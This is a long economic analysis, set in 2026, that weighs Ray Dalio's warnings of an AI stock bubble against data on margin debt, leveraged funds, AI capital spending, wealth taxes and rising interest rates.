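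Active individual, or "retail", traders accounted for only about 5.5% of American share trading but roughly 90% of the turnover in leveraged funds, according to Ultumus' *Leveraged ETFs have stopped being a niche trade. The charts prove it*. That supports Dalio's complaint about crapshooting, at least for these funds. According to TheStreet Pro's *The hottest ETFs of 2026 come with a dangerous warning label* (2026), the funds appeal to people whose brokers have not approved them to borrow or trade options. The article cites the American securities regulator's finding that retail accounts made up 92% of the holders of 26 popular funds tied to single shares in January 2023.

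Ordinary savers were also more exposed to a fall in share prices than they used to be. American households' wealth in shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026). Finance News Network's *BIS Warns on Global Financial Stability Risks* reported that by the summer the ratio exceeded its dot-com level. Much of the increase comes from rising prices, so it does not prove a rush of new investors. A more suggestive sign is the BIS's finding that in the autumn of 2025 retail investors kept putting money into American share funds while institutions gradually withdrew.

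The most striking case of 2026 was Roundhill's fund of memory-chip makers. *ETF Zoo* (2026) describes how it broke the inflow record of a popular bitcoin fund and then fell by 40%. Its assets stayed close to their $25 billion peak because people kept buying, and they must have put in something like $10 billion to offset the loss. These investors treated a large fall as a bargain without waiting to learn why it happened, as people do in a bubble, though one could also call them strong hands because they didn't sell in a panic.

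None of these figures counts first-time shareholders, so they can't be compared well with Dalio's measure for the whole market, which was at the 55th percentile in early 2024 and went above the 90th in the rush of 2020. For the Magnificent Seven in 2024, he looked instead at trading, which was close to a record in dollars but unremarkable as a share of the companies' value.

The evidence on sentiment is mixed. FactSet counted 337 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI between mid-March and mid-June, the most in ten years. That is about two-thirds of the index, compared with "more than a third" of recent calls when Dalio did his 2024 update. Stock analysts were also enthusiastic, rating 69% of technology shares a "buy" and setting price targets that implied a 23.4% rise for the sector within a year. Only 4.8% of ratings across the whole index were "sell", but analysts are usually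 optimistic, so this figure should be compared with the one for calmer years.

Investors were choosier. In the last week of July, Microsoft rose by 18% and Amazon by 10% after reporting results, while Alphabet fell by 4% and Meta by nearly 10%. All four had reported strong profits. Lichtenberg took this as a sign that investors no longer rewarded AI spending for its own sake. The S&P 500 ended July moderately lower, according to LPL Research's *Weekly Market Commentary August 3, 2026* (2026). Companies that beat profit forecasts gained only 0.4% on average around their announcements, less than the usual 1.0%.

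When good news lifts a stock only slightly, buyers may be sceptical, or they may have expected even better news. By Dalio's reasoning, such high expectations would be a warning, because people who already expect the best have usually already bought. The falls in Alphabet and Meta fit scepticism better. In 2024 he thought the mood around the Magnificent Seven was bullish but not excessively so, and that description would also have fit the summer of 2026. However, these signs are all indirect and do not measure how many investors were optimistic, unlike the surveys that Bridgewater uses.

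### Borrowing to buy shares

Margin debt is money that investors borrow from their brokers against their shares. It reached $1.502 trillion by the end of June 2026, according to FINRA's *Margin Statistics*, the monthly figures from the US brokers' regulator. A month later it was down to $1.417 trillion, still 39% more than in July 2025. The recent low was $635 billion in October 2023, according to Dukascopy's *Analysis of FINRA Margin Statistics* (2026), so borrowing had more than doubled in under three years.

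Customers' cash balances at the same brokers grew by 11% in the year to July 2026, more slowly than their borrowing. At the end of June, customers owed about $1.06 trillion more than they held in cash there. If brokers had called in the loans, customers would have had to raise most of the money by selling shares or drawing on savings elsewhere.

A record in dollars means little by itself, because share prices and the economy also grow. Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* (2026) put investors' total borrowing in June at about 4.6% of yearly economic output but only 1.5% of the value of the broad share market. A commentary published by the broker Webull compared it with the S&P 500 alone and found it was 2.3%, in line with the average since 1997. Comparing debt with share values is reassuring but misleading in a boom. If prices and borrowing both double, the ratio stays the same, but investors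 still owe the full amount if prices then halve.

Continuum Economics tried to deal with this by building an index from the size of margin debt relative to the economy, how far it stood above its trend, and how long it had stayed there. The June 2026 reading was in the top tenth of all readings. The index was also high around the 1987 crash, the dot-com peak and the 2008 financial crisis, but it rose above 80 out of 100 in early 2014 too, when only a pause followed. Borrowing was growing more slowly than before past crashes. Webull's commentary gives yearly increases of 80% in March 2000, 63% in 2007 and 72% in 2021, all well above the 39% of July 2026.

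Leverage had changed more than any other measure since 2024, when Dalio put it at the 23rd percentile for the whole market, the lowest of his published readings, and saw no excessive borrowing in the Magnificent Seven. Continuum's 90th-percentile reading comes from a different index, so the two don't show that leverage rose from the 23rd percentile to the 90th. But they describe opposite conditions, and the dollar figures are consistent with both.

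Leveraged funds add to this borrowing but don't appear in the margin statistics. They held close to $200 billion in mid-2026, much of it tied to AI, chips, Tesla and cryptocurrency, according to Chessum (2026) in *Leveraged ETFs Gain Momentum as Borrow Demand Builds*. *ETFs Just Set a Trading Volume Record* gives a lower total of about $175 billion, barely 1% of all the money in American exchange-traded funds, but reports that these funds produced about 40% of the trading. Not all of that trading was a bet on rising prices, since some investors borrow shares in leveraged funds and sell them to bet on a fall or protect other holdings (Chessum, 2026).

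A typical fund of this kind promises twice the return of a share each day. Many buyers assume that this means twice the return over a month or a year, which is wrong. Suppose the share costs $100, falls by 10% to $90 one day and returns to $100 the next. The recovery is a rise of 11.1%, because it starts from a lower price. For an investor with $100 in the fund, the two days work out as

$100 × (1 − 0.20) × (1 + 0.222) = $97.78

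The share is back where it began, but the investor has lost 2.2% because the fund cut its exposure at the end of the first day. The fund began with $100 of the investor's money and $200 of exposure to the share. After the fall, it had $80 of the investor's money and $180 of exposure. That was more than double the investor's money, so the fund had to cut its exposure by $20 to $160. When the share recovered, the fund earned 11.1% on $160 instead of $180. Someone who had borrowed $100 and held $200 of shares throughout would have got back to $100, minus interest.

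Ten such swings would cost the fund's investor about a fifth of the money, even if the share price ended unchanged. If the share instead rises by 10% on two successive days, it gains 21% and the fund gains 44%, slightly more than double. Such funds therefore do best in the kind of smooth rise that attracts new buyers, and worst once the market becomes volatile. *ETF Zoo* mentions a wave of leveraged and inverse funds launched around SpaceX's stock market debut, one of which lost nearly 30% in a week.

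These funds have to cut their exposure after every fall, even though their owners, unlike people with margin loans, never receive margin calls. At the rate in the example, $200 billion of such funds would have to sell about $40 billion of exposure after a one-day drop of 10% in whatever they track. The BIS judged that such selling probably added to a recent fall in precious metal prices.

### Capital spending and long commitments

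Data centres are now the obvious example of forward purchases, Dalio's sixth measure. The five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud computing networks, were on course to put more than $1 trillion into AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to a BIS figure cited in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The BIS added that the spending was outpacing the companies' profits and free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment).

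In 2024 Dalio already found the Magnificent Seven frothy on this measure. By 2026 they were paying with more borrowed money. AI companies raised $243 billion in bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, had supplied another $200 billion by 2025, up from almost nothing in 2016. Those loans made up 8% of all private credit.

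Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has said that AI accounts for nearly half of all investment-grade bond sales (bonds from borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe), which is a much larger share than the data show. The $243 billion is only about 8% of the $3 trillion in bonds that companies outside finance sold worldwide in 2025. Slok may have been counting only American bonds, a later period or a much broader group of companies. The increase since 2023 is large by either measure.

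Outside contractors build data centres and lease them to the technology companies under long contracts, often with clauses that let the tenant leave early. An exit clause shifts risk from the technology company to the contractor, who still owes the money borrowed for the building if the tenant leaves. The BIS described the construction firms at the end of this chain as having weak finances. It also warned that the terms are "typically poorly disclosed" and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

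Another arrangement links the commitments to the profits discussed above. A cloud company buys a stake in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory promises to buy years of computing power from that company. The promise helps justify building more data centres, and any rise in the laboratory's valuation adds to the cloud company's profits. The future demand, the investment gain and the case for more spending therefore all depend on the same laboratory doing well. The arrangement is not improper, and the laboratory may well need the computing power.

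Aldasoro and colleagues report industry forecasts that global AI investment will rise from $500 billion a year to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030, which would require growth of roughly 57% to 68% a year for four years. BIS economists also modelled the competition as a contest in which each company spends to avoid losing its place. In their model, rivalry drives up spending and shrinks the industry's total gain after costs, which can turn negative even though each company's decision makes sense. The model is a formal version of Dalio's argument in June that a technological race leads to overspending.

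The BIS stopped short of calling the boom a bubble. Companies would also invest heavily if their customers wanted more computing power than they could supply, and capital spending figures look the same in either case until the new capacity opens. The borrowing and the long contracts matter more for Dalio's purposes, because a company with bonds and leases has to keep paying when demand disappoints, while one that spends only its spare cash can stop.

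### Which measures pointed to a bubble

Leverage and forward purchases were the strongest evidence of a bubble in summer 2026. Both had grown a great deal since 2024, leverage more so, and both create fixed obligations that can force people to raise cash. The high CAPE also suggested a bubble, though it had already been high when Dalio saw none. New buyers were weaker evidence, because the clearest speculation was in leveraged funds and a few fashionable themes.

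The forward price-earnings ratio and the mood at the end of July did not point to a bubble, and shares needed only modest growth to beat bonds as long as profits stayed high. Dalio's 2024 definition of a bubble required all six measures together "in high degrees". On the public figures, AI shares were clearly closer to that than they had been two years earlier, but the figures do not support his December 2025 remark that almost all of the measures showed a bubble. Much of the disagreement stems from the level of profits. If profits had fallen back towards their ten-year average, the forward ratio would have looked as alarming as the CAPE.

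## Why Dalio says wealth is not the same as money

Dalio thinks bubbles burst because shareholders need cash and sell their shares to get it, not because profits disappoint. This can happen while profits are still rising. He made this argument on Bartlett's podcast, in his June interview with Bloomberg and, at greatest length, in his essay *The Big Dangers of Big Bubbles with Big Wealth Gaps*, which he posted on X on 20 November 2025.

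1. Wealth is a price multiplied by a quantity, so it grows whenever the price does.
2. People can spend only money, so owners who want to spend their wealth must first sell it or collect income from it.
3. There is much more wealth than money.
4. At some point a debt, a tax or another bill makes many owners need money at the same time.
5. They sell, and prices fall. Lower prices reduce what other owners can borrow and what they feel able to spend, which leads to more selling.

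Dalio concludes that a market is fragile when its wealth is large relative to the amount of money, regardless of what its companies earn. "Bubbles burst when wealth needs to be converted into money," he said in June, according to Livewire.

Dalio applied this idea before the AI boom, in an article for Bridgewater about more than $75 trillion of American debt. He wrote that people hold financial assets only to buy goods and services eventually, and that there was far too much money in those assets at the prices of the time.

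### Wealth that nobody has paid for

Dalio usually illustrates the argument with a start-up. Suppose a founder owns all of a company and sells 5% of it for $50 million. That price values the company at $1 billion, so the founder has $50 million in money and $950 million in shares. The founder is a billionaire on paper, although investors have paid only $50 million. In December 2025 Dalio told the Indian trader Nikhil Kamath that "nobody would pay a billion dollars" for the whole company, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. In the version he gave Bartlett, the company raises the $50 million itself, so the money goes into the company's account and the founder has the paper wealth but no cash.

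Now suppose the founder urgently needs another $50 million, and the only willing buyer thinks the company is worth $500 million. The founder has to sell 10%, and the remaining 85% is worth $425 million at the new price. The founder's total has dropped from $1 billion to $525 million because of a $50 million sale. Nobody received the missing $475 million, which existed only because the first buyer's price was applied to shares that buyer did not buy.

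Large public companies work the same way. A few trades set the price at which everyone values all the other shares. Nvidia's shareholders could not all sell together at today's price, even though one person with ten shares could. The economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument in his newsletter Noahpinion, where he imagines an owner with $299.7 million of shares at $300 each. If the owner tried to sell them all, each sale would lower the price, and the total raised would be much less than $299.7 million. Smith extends this to the world's $454 trillion of wealth, a lot of which would vanish if everyone tried to spend it at once.

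Paper wealth is still real. Most owners have no plans to sell at the same time as everyone else, and a share that pays a good income is worth having even if its owner never sells it. But some valuations are more reliable than others. Thousands of investors trade Nvidia's shares every day, while a start-up's valuation may come from one negotiation with a few buyers. Those buyers often get better terms than the founder, such as the right to get their money back first if the company fails, so applying their price to the founder's shares overstates what those shares are worth. OpenAI and Anthropic were still valued this way in the summer of 2026.

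### What a fall does to a borrower

In the podcast's other example, an AI share falls from $100 to $25 after its owner has borrowed against it. The result depends heavily on the size of the loan, which the example doesn't specify, and on what the owner did with the money. Suppose the loan is $50.

| What the owner did with the $50 | Owner's net wealth at $100 a share | Owner's net wealth at $25 a share |
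|---|---|---|
| Kept it in the bank | $100 | $25 |
| Bought another half share | $100 | −$12.50 |
| Spent it | $50 | −$25 |

An owner who kept the borrowed $50 has lost a lot, but can repay the lender without selling anything. One who spent it has to sell the share for $25 and still owes $25. Both took out the same loan, so debt forces people to sell only when they don't have the cash to repay it.

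In practice, the lender would probably act long before the share fell to $25. Suppose it caps the loan at 70% of the share's value. A $50 loan reaches that limit when the share price falls to $50 ÷ 0.7, or $71.43. At any lower price, the owner must find cash or the lender will sell. If it sells the whole share at $71.43, it recovers its $50 and the owner keeps $21.43. Owners end up owing more than their shares are worth mainly when prices fall too fast for lenders to sell in time.

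An owner who sells only part of the holding has to sell more than the amount by which the loan exceeds the lender's limit, because selling shares also reduces the collateral. If the price falls by another tenth, to $64.29, the lender will allow a loan of only $45, which is $5 less than the owner has borrowed. To get back to 70%, the owner has to sell $16.67 of shares, about a quarter of the holding. If many owners have similar loans, a moderate fall can therefore lead to a lot of selling, which makes another fall more likely.

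Dalio thinks this happened in America between 1927 and 1933. According to Wallstreetcn's translation of his essay, people in the late 1920s bought shares on credit, so they didn't have to sell anything else to pay for them. Their borrowing pushed up prices, which made more people want to buy. Strong demand for loans and the policy of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, then raised interest rates. Borrowers had to sell shares to repay their loans, some defaulted, and lenders cut back.

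### How much wealth there is for each dollar of money

The essay's main chart compares the value of American shares with the amount of money from 1900 to 2024. The ratio is now above 400%, higher than in 1929, 2000 or 2021, according to Business Today's *‘Watch out for a burst’* (2025). But a month later Dalio told Kamath that shares were worth about three times the amount of money, roughly the same ratio as in 1929 and 2000, and that all wealth was worth about eight and a half times the amount of money. IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio Says US Facing Worse Than a Recession* misstated the second ratio as "850% more" wealth than money, but eight and a half times as much is 750% more.

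Ratios of four to one and three to one cannot both be right for the same shares and the same money. One may include private companies, or the two may be based on different definitions of money. Dalio uses the word "money" loosely. He told Kamath that "money is debt", that gold is money that doesn't depend on anyone's promise, and that bitcoin is also a form of money. These views are defensible in a discussion of what to save in, but they make it hard to know what he counts as money in his ratio.

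The essay gives more striking figures for households, which it says have about $150 trillion of wealth but less than $5 trillion in cash or deposits, a ratio of at least 30 to one. The wealth figure is reasonable and may be low. McKinsey's *Household wealth watch* puts American household wealth at $175 trillion in 2025. The cash figure looks much too low. According to a commentary on Webull, households have about $5 trillion more cash than the long-term trend, or 33% above it, which implies a trend of about $15 trillion and a total of about $20 trillion.

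Dalio's figure probably covers only banknotes and current accounts. The larger total would also include savings accounts and money-market funds, which most people can convert to spendable money within days. With $175 trillion of wealth and $20 trillion of cash, the ratio is a little under nine to one, close to the figure he gave Kamath. So the essay's household comparison makes cash look about three times as scarce as it is.

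Two more of the essay's charts compare the ratio of share values to money with returns over the following ten years. According to Business Today, they suggest that shares will return a low to mid single-digit percentage a year over the next decade, and zero or less after inflation. That forecast may well be right, but it does not show that money is what matters. The ratio rises whenever share prices do, as the CAPE and every other valuation measure tend to, and high valuations have often come before poor decades. To support Dalio's theory, his ratio would have to predict returns better than those simpler measures. That would be hard to test, because the record since 1900 contains only about 12 separate decades.

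### Whether selling uses up money

When someone sells a share, the buyer's money passes to the seller, who can spend it again. Given time, $20 trillion of cash could pay for any amount of selling. Business Today quotes Dalio as saying that bubbles burst "because the money flowing into the asset begins to dry up", but the money that buys an existing share leaves with the seller. Prices depend on how much people want to own shares at a given price, so they can fall with hardly any selling, for example when bad news arrives overnight and every buyer offers less in the morning.

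Bank loans are an important exception. If a shareholder sells shares to repay a bank, the bank cancels the loan and the deposit that repaid it, and that money no longer exists. When a bank makes a loan, it creates money by crediting the borrower with a new deposit. The essay's statement that only central banks can create money is therefore true of banknotes and bank reserves, but not of most of the money people spend. This correction helps Dalio's argument, because bank lending increases both share prices and the amount of money during a boom, and repayments reduce both during a bust.

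Owners can also get money from wealth without selling it. Dalio acknowledges in passing that they can collect income. If companies pay out half their profits, as in the estimate for August 2026 above, shareholders receive about 2.5% of the share price each year. Some of that comes through buybacks, which pay only shareholders who sell, and many young AI companies pay nothing. Owners can also borrow against their shares, as many rich people do to avoid the tax on a sale. That works well while prices rise, but in a crash, when owners most need cash, lenders want less exposure to shares.

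Central banks can create money when everybody wants it, and Dalio's essay describes them doing so. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt broke the government's promise to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price, the central bank printed money, and gold rose by about 70%. Dalio writes that this relieved the shortage of money, helped important debtors, raised asset prices and stimulated the economy. He also cites President Richard Nixon's decision to end the dollar's link with gold in 1971. Before 1913, when the United States had no central bank, defaults and falling prices were more common.

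A modern central bank therefore seems able to avoid a general shortage of money, at the risk of inflation. That risk is a good argument for owning some gold, as Dalio recommends, but the bank's ability to prevent a shortage weakens the claim that a large amount of wealth relative to money must end in a depression. Investors who paid too much for AI shares could still lose money, because a central bank can lend against assets and buy bonds but cannot increase a company's future profits.

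I would describe the danger differently from Dalio. If many investors rush to sell, they can run out of buyers at close to the current price, even when there is plenty of money.

### How far forced selling moves prices

In 1992 the American economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why sellers can struggle to find buyers just when they need them. The company that would pay most for a specialised asset is usually another company in the same industry. If the whole industry is in trouble, that company is short of cash too, so the asset goes to an outsider who has less use for it and pays less. Economists call this a fire sale. A data centre full of AI chips is a specialised asset of this kind, since its natural buyers are other AI companies. The head of an AI company mentioned on the podcast was raising money to buy struggling competitors in a downturn, which would make the company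 an industry buyer that still had cash. If enough companies do the same, the discounts will be smaller.

Fire sales happen in shares too. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (Frøseth, 2026) summarises a 2007 study by Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford of mutual funds whose investors had withdrawn a lot of money. Coval and Stafford found that the funds' selling pushed down the prices of shares that many of them held, and that those prices later recovered. This supports Dalio's claim that a need for cash can lower prices without any bad news about profits.

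The recovery is harder for him to explain. If forced selling were the only cause of a crash, prices would bounce back once the sellers had their cash. A fall that lasts for years needs another cause, and the simplest is that the shares had been too expensive for the profits that followed. Dalio plays down future profits, but they largely determine whether prices recover soon after a crash or stay low.

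The best-known estimate for the market as a whole comes from the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen. They measured how prices changed when money moved into or out of funds for reasons unrelated to economic news. According to Frøseth, they found that each dollar invested in American shares raised the market's total value by about $5, with estimates from $3 to $8. A dollar of selling should have the opposite effect. They attribute this to rules that fix how much pension funds, insurers and index funds hold in shares, which leave few large investors able to buy when others sell.

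In the traditional theory, which Fama defends, the effect should be far smaller, because investors compete to buy shares that have fallen without bad news. A sceptic can also question whether the fund flows were unconnected to news. If investors moved money because they had learned something about the economy, that news would explain part of the price change. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, starts instead from the way traders' orders move prices and reaches a result he considers consistent with Gabaix and Koijen's. He puts the multiplier "of order unity", meaning closer to 1 than to 10 or a tenth. In his model it is larger for volatile shares and smaller for heavily traded ones. Shares in the big AI companies are both volatile and heavily traded, so it is unclear whether forced selling would hurt them more than other shares.

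These estimates give a rough idea of how far selling by borrowers could push the market down. Suppose all Americans with margin loans, which totaled about $1.4 trillion in July 2026, sold enough shares to repay them. With a multiplier of 5, the market would lose around $7 trillion, or 11% of the S&P 500's value of roughly $65 trillion. With a multiplier of 8, it would lose 17%. Either would be a serious loss, but far smaller than the 75% loss in a fall from $100 to $25. The calculation leaves out hedge funds' other borrowing and leveraged funds, and the multiplier may be higher in a panic than in the calmer periods that produced the estimates. Even so, a crash on the scale of 1929 would require many people without debts to sell, or to stop wanting shares at the old price.

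### Wealth taxes

People usually need cash to pay debts, but Dalio focuses most in his essay on a wealth tax, which people owe on what they own instead of what they earn. Most of the richest Americans' gains come from assets that have risen in price, and they owe no income tax on those gains until they sell. Governments that need revenue are therefore under pressure to tax the wealth itself, and taxpayers would then have to sell some of it.

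Business Today reports Dalio's calculation that, because households have $150 trillion, a tax of 1% to 2% would require $1 trillion to $2 trillion in cash every year. But 1% to 2% of $150 trillion is $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion. Wallstreetcn's translation says the cash needed would "exceed" $1 trillion to $2 trillion, which is true but oddly worded. The figures would work if the tax applied only to the richest tenth of households. According to the essay, they own about two-thirds of all wealth, which would be $100 trillion. Dalio adds that only the wealthy would pay, but he does not calculate how that would change the total.

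It makes an enormous difference. The figures below for the three smallest groups use the 2024 wealth totals in Conversable Economist (2024) and assume that nobody avoids the tax.

| Who pays | Their wealth | Yearly tax at 1% | Yearly tax at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | $150 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Richest 10% | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Richest 1% | $44 trillion | $440 billion | $880 billion |
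| Richest 0.1% | $20 trillion | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| About 800 billionaire households | $5.7 trillion | $57 billion | $114 billion |

Frøseth gives a formula for what such a tax would do to share prices:

percentage fall in prices ≈ M × tax rate × share of the market that taxpayers own

Here M is Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier. The richest tenth of Americans own about 90% of shares, so with a multiplier of 5, a 1% tax on those holdings would lower prices by 5 × 1% × 0.9, or 4.5%. A 2% tax would lower them by 9%. With a multiplier of 1, the falls would be 0.9% and 1.8%. The formula assumes that people pay the tax on their shares by selling some of them, without using dividends or savings, and that none of the money returns to the market after the government spends it. Both assumptions exaggerate the fall. But the fall could also be larger than the formula predicts, because the tax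 would recur every year and investors might sell before it arrived.

Two other papers describe how the damage could spread. In *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026), each taxpayer's loss depends on how much all the others sell. But the model assumes that prices fall with the square root of the amount sold, so four times as much selling only doubles the fall. *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) adds the cost of selling. If a seller loses 20% of the price by selling in a hurry, a tax bill of $100 requires the sale of $125 of shares. When these costs rise in a falling market, the tax is most expensive while investors' shares are losing value.

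California's Proposition 40, on the ballot on 3 November 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 5% on the entire net worth of residents with at least $1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. Most of the money would go to health care. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure but could not reach a deal with the union behind it before the deadline for withdrawing it, Time (2026) reported. The tax would apply to people who lived in California at the start of 2026, so they could not avoid it by moving away afterward, though the California Budget Center expected a court challenge to that rule.

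Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns*, called the proposal the kind of shock that "could force mass liquidations". That seems unlikely for the market as a whole. Taking 5% from every US billionaire would have raised $285 billion at 2024 values, and only a few hundred of them live in California, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026). The risk is different for individual companies, because a founder whose fortune is almost entirely shares in one AI company would have little else to sell.

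Norway has a yearly wealth tax of about 1%, which starts at a fairly modest 1.9 million kroner and values listed shares at 80% of their market price. The tax has lasted, which shows that such a tax need not cause a crash. It is only a partial guide to the United States because Norwegians can sell their foreign shares with little effect on world prices, while rich Americans own most of the US market.

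Kamath asked Dalio whether people could pay a wealth tax in shares instead of money. Dalio said no, because governments need money to spend and cannot feed people with a piece of farmland. He dismissed the idea too quickly, since a government could keep the shares, collect the dividends and sell slowly when prices were good. Much of the danger he describes comes from having to pay in cash by a deadline, and a law could also let people pay over several years.

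Dalio also objects to wealth taxes because rich people may leave, the taxes are hard to administer, and governments may use the money less productively than investors would. He says he would prefer a tax of perhaps 5% to 10% on unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of things people have not sold. This is in tension with his main argument, since people who have only assets would still need cash to pay it, and he warns in the same essay that taxing unrealised gains would make forced selling especially severe. One advantage of his alternative is that there are fewer gains to tax when prices fall, whereas a wealth tax still takes its percentage of whatever is left.

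### The effect on spending

A fall in share prices affects people who own no shares mainly because shareholders spend less. Roytburg reports that the richest tenth of Americans hold nearly 90% of shares and account for roughly half of consumer spending. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, found that nearly all the growth in consumption came from the wealthiest households, while poorer ones were cutting back. If AI shares fell sharply, the first people to lose money would be those whose spending had kept shops and restaurants busy.

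How much they would cut back is less certain. Rich people do not usually need to sell shares to cover everyday expenses, and they tend to reduce spending by less than others would for each dollar lost. If households spent 3 cents a year less for every dollar of wealth lost, a $10 trillion fall in share prices would reduce spending by $300 billion a year, somewhat over 1% of American consumer spending. That could turn a weak economy into a recession, particularly if companies also stopped building data centres. It would not produce another Great Depression without the defaults and the collapse in lending that Dalio describes in 1929–33.

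He also expects political consequences. By his figures, the poorest 60% of Americans own only about 5% of shares, so they gain little from the boom but can lose their jobs in the bust. In the 1930s, anger among poorer Americans helped Roosevelt replace President Herbert Hoover, and the top rate of income tax rose to 79%, from 25% in the 1920s. Dalio fears that similar pressure could now produce a wealth tax that bursts the bubble. In his 1930s example, however, taxes rose after the crash.

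## Rising interest rates as a trigger

By October, Dalio thought rising interest rates were close to bursting the bubble. Rates can jump in an afternoon, without the new law that a wealth tax requires.

### How higher rates lower share prices

In Dalio's account, higher rates act as a trigger partly because borrowers have to find more cash. Brokers usually charge more for margin loans when short-term rates rise. Americans owed $1.417 trillion on these loans in July 2026, so a rise of one percentage point would cost them about $14 billion more a year, or roughly 0.02% of the S&P 500's value. Even if they sold shares to pay all of it, prices would hardly move. Borrowers need much larger sums when a loan expires and they cannot replace it, or when falling prices shrink their collateral. Higher rates therefore cause forced selling mainly after something else has brought prices down.

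Higher rates also make bonds more attractive relative to shares. Dalio made this point in June, Lichtenberg reported. In August, payments to shareholders had to grow by just over 2% a year for shares to beat bonds. At early December's bond yields and share prices, but still using August's profit forecasts, they had to grow by about 2.5% a year, or 3.8% if profits first fell back to their ten-year average.

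The boom itself can also push rates up. On this view, a boom tends to bring about its own end, because companies and newly rich shareholders spend more, consumer prices rise, and the central bank raises rates to slow the economy.

Shares can also fall when rates rise even if nobody has borrowed, because their present value drops. With steadily growing dividends, that value is again

price = dividend / (required return − growth)

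Suppose a share will pay a $3 dividend next year, its dividends grow by 5% a year, and investors require a return of 8%. The share is worth $3 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or $100. If investors require 9%, it is worth $3 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $75, a quarter less. With growth of only 2%, the same rise in the required return would lower the price by 14%. Fast-growing companies' shares are more sensitive to this rise because more of their value lies in distant payments. When the required return goes from 8% to 9%, $100 due next year loses about 1% of its present value, while $100 due in ten years loses about 9%.

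The price drops by a quarter only if the rise is permanent and growth stays the same. If inflation adds a point to both the required return and the growth of dividends, the share is still worth $100. It also keeps its value if AI makes the whole economy grow faster, raising rates and dividend growth by the same amount. The effect on the price therefore depends on why rates have risen, and whether real rates (rates after inflation) have risen too.

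Share prices react much less to the Federal Reserve than the formula suggests. In 2005 the economists Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner estimated that an unexpected quarter-point cut in the Fed's main rate raised American share prices by about 1%. An unexpected rise of the same size should lower them by roughly as much, whereas the formula gives a fall of nearly 8% for a permanent quarter-point rise in the example above. The difference is probably because investors expect the Fed to reverse its moves eventually.

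### Rates and inflation in 2026

Dalio's figure of 3.5% to 4% for inflation was accurate. When the podcast came out, the latest figures put annual consumer price inflation at 3.5% in June, down from 4.2% in May, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady for 5th time in a row* (2026). Inflation then eased to 3.4% in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 3.4 over the year in July 2026*, and was back up to 3.7% in September. October has no yearly figure because the 2025 government shutdown left statisticians without prices to compare. But prices rose by 0.4% that month, more than analysts had expected, according to Cameron's *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026).

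All of these figures are well above the Fed's 2% target. Kevin Warsh, President Donald Trump's appointee, became the Fed's chair in May. On 29 July, the day before the podcast's release, its rate-setting committee voted 9–3 to keep its main rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, with all three dissenters favouring a rise. Warsh insisted on the 2% target but suggested that rising bond-market rates were countering inflation for now. As he spoke, investors sold shares and long-term government bonds. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5%, and the yield on 30-year US government bonds (Treasuries) briefly touched its highest level since 2007, according to *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

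The yield on two-year Treasuries, which depends mostly on what investors expect the Fed to do soon, fell that day. Axios attributed the sell-off in long-term bonds to doubts that Warsh would back his words with higher rates. The bond market tested Warsh severely, as Dalio had suggested in June it would.

The table's figures for early 2026 and September come from *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (Veiga, 2026), those for July come from Fortune (2026), and those for December come from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

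| Date in 2026 | Fed's main rate | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lows at the start of the year | 3.5–3.75% | 3.50% | 4.20% | – |
| 29 July | 3.5–3.75% | – | 4.67% | 5.21% |
| 3 September | 3.5–3.75% | 4.34% | 4.77% | – |
| 3 December | 3.75–4% | 4.86% | 5.07% | 5.42% |

The Fed raised its rate in September for the first time in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*. In October it held the rate by 10 votes to 2, and both dissenters again wanted a rise, Gioino reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026). By 2 December traders were almost certain that the Fed would raise the rate by a quarter point at its 8–9 December meeting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Economists in a poll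 thought another rise was likely in early 2027, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026).

Much of the increase in yields came from real rates, which are adjusted for inflation. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's July meeting, higher real rates accounted for a recent rise of 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points, while long-term inflation expectations stayed close to the target. On 3 December inflation-protected ten-year Treasuries yielded 2.93%, which implies that investors expected inflation of only about 2.1% a year over the decade. A rise in real rates is worse for shares than a rise in yields that only reflects inflation, unless faster growth explains it.

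The AI boom was only part of the cause of rising rates. War with Iran had driven up oil prices since February, and the Fed blamed such shocks for some of the inflation. But Fed Chairman Warsh also said in October that business investment was probably growing at about a double-digit pace, led by technology (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Richmond (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*, linked the rise in long-term yields to AI spending and government deficits. Both increase demand for loans, much as Dalio says share buyers did in the late 1920s.

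One of Dalio's warning signs has faded since the summer. In June he cited long-term rates rising relative to short-term ones as an early signal of a debt crisis. Between early September and early December, the gap between ten-year and two-year yields halved, from 0.43 to 0.21 percentage points, because the two-year yield rose faster. That looks more like investors preparing for the Fed to raise rates than like lenders losing faith in the government.

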